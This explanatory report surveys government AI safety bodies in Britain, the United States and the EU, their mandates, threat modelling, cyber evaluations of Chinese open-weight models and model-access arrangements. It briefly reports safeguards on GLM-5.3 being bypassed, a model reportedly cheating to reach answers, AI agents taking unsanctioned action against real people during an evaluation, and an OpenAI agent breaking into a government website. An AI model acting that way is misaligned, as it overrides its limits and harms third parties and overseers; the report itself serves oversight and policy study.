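# What "preventing and mitigating AI risk" means in practice for a government safety body

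## Government AI safety bodies and their mandates

A government AI safety body is an institute, centre or regulator whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most do research, test AI models and give advice. A few concentrate on technical standards, and the European Union's body can fine companies. The first opened in Britain in November 2023. Three years later, nine countries and the EU belonged to an international network of such bodies, and India and China had set up their own outside it.

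Most of the work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the best-known ones. Their generality is awkward for governments because a company trains one model to write software, read scientific papers and operate a computer, and those skills are as useful to a criminal as to a hospital.

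Government AI safety bodies repeatedly name four harms that they look for. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, a model finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them, which lets attackers do more with less skill. The bodies also fear that a model could coach a novice through steps in making biological or chemical weapons that used to take years of training. Loss of control means that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Manipulation means that people use AI, or AI systems act on their own, to shift opinions and behaviour on a large scale. Cyberattack is the least hypothetical of the four. After an attack on Britain's welfare ministry in autumn 2026, the prime minister said that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work (Prime Minister's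 Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Government AI safety bodies grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there concluded that powerful AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same week, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States announced its own. Ilott and Leung, AISI's then director and its chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that there was "no playbook" to follow. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. By November 2024, AISI had ten counterparts.

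### Prevention and mitigation

These bodies describe their purpose as preventing and mitigating risk. Prevention means making a harmful event less likely, while mitigation means reducing the harm that follows once a dangerous capability exists or a harmful event happens.

Measures that keep something from happening are, strictly, prevention, but AI developers mostly call them mitigation too. In its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, OpenAI graded each model "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation", and its mitigations included refusals, which stop misuse before it starts. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists filters against misuse under "deployment mitigations" and protection against model theft under "security mitigations". Governments have adopted the same usage. The negotiators at Seoul agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities "without appropriate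 mitigations", and the AI Security Institute states on its home page that part of its job is to "develop and test risk mitigations". Ordinary civil-service usage is just as loose. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent ministry, reported that its main departmental risks had not materialised in the year to March 2026, and gave much of the credit to "mitigations and governance" (DSIT, 2026).

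Suppose someone wants to start an epidemic and asks a chatbot for help. The developer has added a filter that makes the chatbot refuse questions about weapons, and the government keeps a stockpile of vaccines. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given year and *H* is the harm an attack would cause, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. The filter lowers *p* and the vaccines lower *H*. If each halves its own factor, a quarter of the expected harm remains.

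The filter leaves the dangerous capability in the model and limits its effects, which fits the definition of mitigation. Whether it prevents or mitigates, though, depends on which event one counts from. A developer counts from the day its model acquires the capability, so it calls the filter mitigation. A health ministry counts from the outbreak, so it would call the same filter prevention. The developers' usage is therefore less careless than it looks, and speakers can avoid the confusion by naming the event. "Safeguard" is a neutral word for any technical measure, such as a refusal or a filter, that a developer uses to stop misuse.

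The two measures also fail in different ways, which matters more for policy than their labels do. A filter protects only the model that carries it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) can try to remove the filter. A vaccine works whichever model the attacker used, if any, but only against the diseases planners expected, and an attacker who knows which vaccines are stockpiled can choose a different disease. The multiplication above assumes that *p* and *H* change independently, but they don't when an attacker adapts to the defenses.

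Britain funds both sides. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out £65 million for watching for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures, £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £120 million for AISI. AISI's share goes largely to testing and research, and testing by itself changes neither *p* nor *H*. Ilott and Leung write that evaluations give governments an empirical basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene". Risk falls when somebody acts on the results, such as when a developer repairs a filter or a minister orders vaccines.

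### Three types of body

AISI is a research organisation inside a ministry. Its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI. It tests models before and after release, researches ways to make them safer, funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants, and briefs policymakers. It does not license anything, and Ilott and Leung stressed that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

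AISI also cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on developers' goodwill, and that only new legislation would change that. In autumn 2026, for example, British testers lost access to new models for 17 days after the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold them. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 of government plans to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they thought critical to its power and independence, but two years later it still had no power to compel developers.

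In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", the ministry that serves the prime minister. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described the institute as answering to a new unit at Number 10, and worried that the reshuffle had spread the rest of AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp. When AISI's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the web page's footer still placed the institute in DSIT.

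The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The £120 million from October 2026 is additional, but the Treasury did not say how many years it covers. It would nearly triple the annual budget if spent in one year, or increase it by about 60 per cent if spread over three. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office cited a larger sum of £500 million, but this also pays for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it does not indicate how much AISI can spend.

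The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates their models and those of foreign rivals, and helps companies write voluntary standards. NIST specifies no headcount or budget for this mandate. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor, a small fraction of what AISI had.

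The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in early 2024. Under the EU AI Act, only the Commission supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, and it does so through the Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines. The Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, similar to AISI's total, but many of them promote AI research and adoption or deal with other parts of the Act. Because of this mix of work, and because the Office is funded from the Commission's general budget, outsiders cannot easily work out what Europe spends on the safety of frontier models.

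### What the verbs commit a body to

A mandate is mostly a list of verbs, and each verb brings its own work, its own customers and its own way of failing.

*Understanding* a risk means doing research, with no deadline or fixed product. AISI's research areas range from cyber misuse to alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not behave as intended). This wording lets scientists study a danger before anyone can show that it is real. It also means that AISI could fully meet this part of its mandate even if no model became safer.

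A safety body can *inform* only if someone reads what it writes. AISI had a very senior reader in November 2026, when its directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. He cited his conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies when he said that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all". The weakness of informing is that a minister may read the letter and do nothing.

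The British and American mandates both include testing in some form, which requires a body to obtain models, hire people who can break them and keep up with release dates. According to DSIT, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026, up from 16 at its first anniversary. NIST directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. AISI also studies whether models could copy themselves, do AI research on their own or manipulate people. Loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens, so the word "demonstrable" probably steers American testers away from it, though it does not forbid the work. CAISI has an explicit duty that AISI lacks, which is to examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

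CAISI's mandate to assist industry makes companies its customers. Its staff help firms draft voluntary standards. This secures their cooperation, but it also gives the centre a reason to avoid disputes with the companies it evaluates.

CAISI differs most sharply from its British counterpart, AISI, in its duty to represent American interests abroad. NIST expects the centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international standards. The comparable line in AISI's mandate is about collaborating and sharing findings with allies. CAISI's mandate names no foreign government, but the EU AI Office enforces rules of this sort on American companies. CAISI and the EU AI Office are therefore partners in measurement, but their mandates put them on opposing sides over regulation.

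Only the EU AI Office has a mandate to enforce, so it must follow legal procedure. It has to gather evidence that will hold up in court, hear the company's side and give reasons for its decisions, which takes time that a research institute can spend on the next model. The AI Act also requires the Commission to build expertise in AI through the Office, since a regulator that cannot measure a model's abilities has to take the company's word for them.

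Politicians add to a safety body's tasks over time. On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered AISI's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies. Two weeks earlier Cavanaugh and Camilleri had proposed that AISI also help build up Britain's private AI testing industry. They thought this would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate", and they warned against overstretching the technical staff, a warning that also applies to Burnham's additions.

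### Bodies in other countries

Few other governments have copied any of the three exactly. The table gives the nearest match for each of eight countries. The classification is rough because several of these bodies both do research and write guidance.

| Country | Body | Nearest type | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Standards centre and contact point | A state agency for information technology |
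| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Research organisation | A state electronics research institute |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research organisation | A university research centre |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Research organisation | The industry ministry |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Research organisation with an advisory role | The industry department |
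| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Research organisation, spread over universities and other partners | The electronics and IT ministry's AI programme |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Research organisation, formed from existing state bodies | Joint direction by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Research organisation, formed from existing institutes | A state-backed association outside any single ministry |

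None of the eight is a regulator. Where binding AI rules exist, another authority applies them. South Korea's science ministry enforces the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration enforces China's rules on AI services. Comparing countries only by their safety institutes would therefore miss the power China has over its developers.

Six of the eight belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. The members met in Seoul in 2026 as they completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. Separately, Singapore's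 institute has written about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short. The EU AI Office is the only regulator in the group, which helps explain why the network's members agree on measurement methods and leave out legal questions.

### The changes of name

The Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its largest members had started dropping the word "safety" from their own names by then or soon afterwards.

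Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name reflected a focus on protection against "the risks AI poses to national security", according to DSIT's *Performance report*. Ministers said at the time that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research changed less than the announcement suggested. In 2024, Ilott and Leung listed the subjects of its tests as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The current list has cyber misuse, safeguards and autonomy, and still includes human influence and societal resilience, which are not usually considered security topics. Alignment and control now have their own headings. The mission sentence changed by about two words, from an "empirical understanding of the safety" of advanced AI to a scientific understanding of its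 risks.

The American body has changed its name twice. In May 2025, before the first change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. In June the Commerce Department instead chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety". Canada's institute has the same initials, which makes older documents easy to misread. The department kept the earlier institute's work on voluntary agreements, guidelines and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and added duties to resist foreign regulation and pursue American dominance in standards.

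The second change, in autumn 2026, was in terminology. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the new term became the government's preferred one in official documents. CAISI was renamed CAISSI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but CAISSI's mandate uses "SI systems" to mean what everyone else calls AI. The centre's duties are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term had no legal definition when Trump signed the order, and his science adviser had 60 days to draft one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

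## Choosing which risks and which models to work on

Safety bodies use threat modelling to turn a general instruction to reduce AI risk into specific tests. Staff name a harm, describe who could cause it and how, and look for the step where AI would make the most difference. They then choose a task that measures how much a model could help with that step and decide, before running the test, what result would call for action.

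AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, said that the institute could not turn test results into estimates of risk without this work. AISI wanted to define capability thresholds, meaning abilities that signal a potentially severe risk and should trigger a response, and to decide in advance which test scores would count as crossing each one, though at the time this was still an aim. Detailed threat models also need secret information about criminals and hostile states. Governments have that information, which is a good reason for them to do the work, but the secrecy means that outsiders see the tests and seldom the reasoning behind them.

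### An illustration: attacks on hospitals

The programme below is an invented example, but the test results in it are real. Its goal is to prevent AI-enabled attacks on hospitals.

"Attack" could mean criminals stealing records, or locking computers so that surgeons cannot operate. If staff choose the second meaning and define the harm as a hospital losing its clinical systems for more than a day, they would want to include attacks on suppliers. In June 2024, criminals locked the systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments.

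A hostile state already has the skills for such an attack. A ransomware gang has the skills but limited labour, and a lone novice has time but no skills. The novice might have to enter the network with a stolen password, move from machine to machine, gain administrator rights, delete the backups and encrypt the remaining data. If the chance of success is 5 per cent for moving between machines and 90 per cent for each of the other four steps, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.05). A model that raises the 5 per cent to 50 makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, while one that makes any one of the other steps certain to succeed raises the overall chance by only a ninth.

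Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the cybercrime economy "isn't bottlenecked by any one task" but could change deeply if AI agents helped with many. If an attack takes a gang 100 hours, 20 of them spent moving between machines, a model that fully automates that step saves 20 hours. A model that halves the time for every step saves 50 hours, but a test of only that step would rate it less dangerous than the first model. To assess the risk from gangs, staff therefore need to measure how much time a model saves across a whole attack.

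The programme could therefore contain four tests:

- A hospital range, which is a simulated network with patient records, scans and backups that the model attacks from one stolen login. Staff could adapt AISI's corporate range, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.
- ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and builds the most powerful attack code it can for each.
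- A novice trial, comparing people who attempt harmless versions of the steps with and without the model.
- A safeguard check, which repeats the hospital range on the public version of the model with its refusals and filters switched on.

The reporting threshold could be one complete attack in 30 attempts on the hospital range. If a model reached it, staff would tell the health ministry and the national cyber security agency within two days and start the novice trial, which is too slow to run on every model. If a model completed ten attacks, staff would send the results to ministers, with a request that the developer strengthen its safeguards.

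Repeated attempts make a test less likely to miss something a model can do only occasionally. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.9¹⁰), but only a 4 per cent chance of failing 30. Extra attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the cost of a long run on one of AISI's ranges at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Thirty runs would cost about $2,550 and $1,400.

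Real models already come near this threshold. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (now CAISSI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded six and seven times. If the hospital range were equally hard, Kimi K3 would probably trigger the first report and the closed models the second. But The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so staff would have to survey real hospital networks to learn how closely they resemble it.

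### What the bodies include and leave out

AISI's rule of thumb in 2024 was to work on the risks that could do the most damage, favour subjects where government has special expertise, and avoid duplicating others' work. Since AISI published its research agenda in May 2025, its staff have also written about fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, what chatbots tell voters and how much AI speeds up office work.

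CAISI's published work has stayed close to the "demonstrable" cyber, biological and chemical risks in its mandate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, hacking, sensitive biology questions and whether outsiders can hijack the model when it works as an agent. It does not test whether the model would evade human oversight or manipulate people.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies whose models carry systemic risk must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The companies therefore do much of the threat modelling themselves, and the EU AI Office judges whether they did it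 properly.

None of these lists of priorities includes bias, and Britain went furthest, ruling out work on both bias and freedom of speech in February 2025. AISI does not check whether AI systems that rank job applicants or flag suspicious benefit claims treat one group unfairly. In Europe, other parts of the AI Act cover such systems.

Supporters of a narrow scope begin with the severity of the risks. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year. Few people outside government can study such attacks safely, whereas universities and equality regulators can examine hiring software without a security clearance. Supporters add that an institute of AISI's size has to refuse most requests, and that it is more likely to survive a change of government if it stays out of disputes over what chatbots may say.

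This argument's weakness is that it depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to one death a year, and the unfair treatment of thousands of actual claimants looks more urgent. The regulators who might take up bias in AISI's place lack its engineers and its early access to models. Categories of harm also overlap. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which is a loss-of-control problem.

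The case for specialising in dangerous tests seems strong, but specialising does not require a ban on studying bias. AISI already studies persuasion and chatbots' tendency to flatter users, and a test for bias would need similar staff and methods. The ban probably did more to settle a political argument than to free up researchers.

### Which models to test

In its first year, AISI chose models that were likely to match or beat the best available on general ability. It judged this partly by how much computing power the developer had used in training, since more computing power usually produces a more capable model. AISI's staff acknowledged that selecting by general ability could miss dangerous systems, and two later cases support their concern. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall but a four-month-old one on hacking, so a ranking by general ability would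 understate its cyber risk. In October 2026, AISI published work on open-weight protein models, which would never appear near the top of a general ranking.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. AISI's staff proposed retesting a model when its developer adds a tool such as web search or lets customers retrain it, or when outsiders find a better way to run it as an agent. In the United States, a model qualifies for early government review if it meets a classified threshold for cyber capability.

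Another criterion is how widely a model is used. CAISI has to track the adoption of foreign systems, and the European Commission can consider the number of business users when it decides whether a model carries systemic risk. The number of users is a better guide to the risk from manipulation, which does more harm the more people it reaches, than to the risk from weapons, where one user may be enough to cause harm.

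Open weights are a reason to give a model higher priority, even if it is not the most capable. A developer can ban users of a closed model, repair its filters or withdraw it, but permanently loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. Saxe was more worried by GLM-5.2, which criminals could run in private, than by Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected users could access.

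### Assessing Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, which made them obvious models to test, both for safety and because of the American government's competition with China. Much of the published work estimates how many months these models lag behind the leading closed ones.

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the leading models. It tested the model in five subjects and used a statistical method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is *p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescaled ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task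 by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics test the two models scored 97 and 100 per cent, but on a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not choose them afterwards to make DeepSeek look worse.

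AISI assessed only cyber capabilities. It chose DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at its release, and tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. It concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the later GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

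| Model and release | Assessor | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 |

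AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards. But an average lag is a poor guide to when a particular ability will arrive. In July, Kimi K3 could not produce attack code that took full control of the target for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models did so for 20 on average. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. An analyst quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety.

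Japan's AI Safety Institute could easily have missed how capable GLM-5.3 was. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the model first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2. Staff found from the logs that it had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that govern how the test software handles a model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34 (52%), with full control of the target in seven tasks. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3, counting the best of three attempts, was about 9.8 (61%). CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, so on this benchmark defenders had about four months before an openly available model performed about as well.

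The two weeks' delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios the security firm Irregular gave it. It completed three, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

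Some of this skill may come from memorisation. The ExploitBench flaws are public, and in a separate Irregular test, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined. This is a reason to doubt that the model can find new flaws equally well. Memorised code could still help someone attack a hospital with old software, because the attacker needs only a known flaw that nobody has patched. Japan's institute suggested that security teams use such results to help decide what to patch first, though it has not tested whether this improves their decisions.

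### Safety or national competition

CAISI chose this subject partly because President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. NIST presented the centre's first DeepSeek report as a response to that order. NIST's list of the centre's work for 2026 includes assessments of four models, all of them Chinese. AISI, by contrast, published evaluations of two American models that year, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI may have kept its results on American models private because companies share those models voluntarily, whereas anyone can download and test open-weight models.

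AISI compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI's charts compare China with the United States. The two comparisons currently cover nearly the same models, but that would change if an American company released the strongest open-weight model. A programme concerned with misuse would give that model the same public scrutiny. CAISI also compared DeepSeek's running costs with those of an American rival, which is relevant to misuse because cheap models help attackers. It reported Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value as well, though the stock-market value doesn't help anyone defend a network.

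Even so, the cyber findings look sound. CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI also published results favorable to the Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the American model it was compared with on five of seven tests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

The two purposes conflict most over how hard testers should try to bring out a model's full abilities. A government that wants to show a national lead gains when a foreign model scores badly, whereas defenders need to know the most harm it can do. AISI said its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned the tests to them. CAISI took some care to avoid this problem. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests and used the company's own prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower.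 Other governments can also check the American results themselves because the weights are public, as Japan's institute did with GLM-5.3, but they cannot check results for a closed American model unless its developer gives them access.

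## Getting access to models and information

A safety body has only the access to a closed model that the developer agrees or is legally required to give. Even skilled testers cannot answer some questions without the right kind of access.

### What each level of access reveals

Testers with an ordinary customer account can learn what any customer could get from a model. They can check whether its refusals and filters resist known tricks, and whether an update has weakened them. But they can't start testing until the model is released, when criminals can use it too. A low score on a dangerous task is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may just have refused.

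Testers can run the same checks on an early version of a model, while the developer can still act on the results. Testing halfway through training gives months of warning, but the finished model may be much more capable than the version tested. Results from late in training do apply to the finished model, but leave little time to fix problems.

Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards so they can tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing to. Suppose model A can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten, while model B can solve 6 per cent and refuses nothing. If A's refusals fall evenly across the tasks, both models score 6 per cent, but anyone who gets past A's refusals can use it to solve ten times as many of the tasks as B. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported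 that AISI had switched off key cyber filters when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Testers also need the public version, with its filters on, to judge how well those filters work.

A safety body needs internal documents to answer questions about a company's own conduct. A developer's test results show what it already knew about a danger, and its logs show what its AI agents have done on and beyond its own systems. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, and nobody could have discovered the break-in by testing a public model. But a body that relies on a company's documents can miss whatever the staff never wrote down or the company chose not to share.

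Government staff stationed inside a company could compare the documents with what engineers do and ask follow-up questions the same day. They would also notice if managers skipped a test to meet a launch date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants for similar reasons, and limits how long each one stays so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Placing two people at each of five AI developers would take ten staff, a little under a tenth of AISI's technical team.

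### Voluntary agreements

AISI and CAISSI both obtain closed models by agreement. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These are not legally binding, so AISI has no right to a particular model at a given time. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, still judged AISI's role in testing to be more institutionalised than the one planned in Washington. This role did little to protect AISI during the 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026.

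CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

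These agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through a government task force on AI and national security. Some tests can take place in classified facilities. NIST's announcement does not mention any government staff posted inside the companies.

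By May 2026 CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total cannot be compared with AISI's count of models tested, because one model may need several evaluations. It also does not distinguish a two-day check from a two-month study, or show how often developers changed a model because of the results.

Developers have reason to cooperate because they get free testing from people who know what hostile states are attempting, and because they stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer and can make trouble for them. Levi and colleagues warned that companies staying out of the newer American scheme might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. But in any voluntary arrangement, a company expecting bad results has the most reason to stay away. Testers who depend on goodwill also have a reason to phrase their findings gently.

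### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump created an additional route to American models, led by the security agencies. The text of his order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the main American electronic spying agency, and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA share the work.
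2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one that passes the benchmark's threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its secrets and limit what officials may do with the model.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
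5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order rules out using this process as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Many accounts instead describe the period as a review before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

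The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, although CAISSI could still test it under its own agreements. The order gives CAISSI no named role and only requires officials to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST.

The law firm WilmerHale noted in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order gave the government no veto over launches. The firm expected hard bargaining over what companies would provide, including trade secrets and model weights, and who would receive it. The order left those details to a framework that officials had to write by 1 August.

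### The framework the White House withheld

On 4 August, White House staff went through their AI model evaluation framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on the meetings.

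Trump's AI framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies would review each model, and its developer would keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

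The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict companies' use of their own unreleased models, which few earlier proposals did. There is a case for excluding open models, since the government can download them without permission. But the exclusion means that an American company planning to publish a model's weights gets no review before release, while it could still decide not to publish them.

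The government explained its secrecy in a letter to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter. Officials argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that some papers contained legal advice or internal deliberation. Some of this secrecy makes practical sense, because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign spy service with the list of partners would know where to look for an unreleased model.

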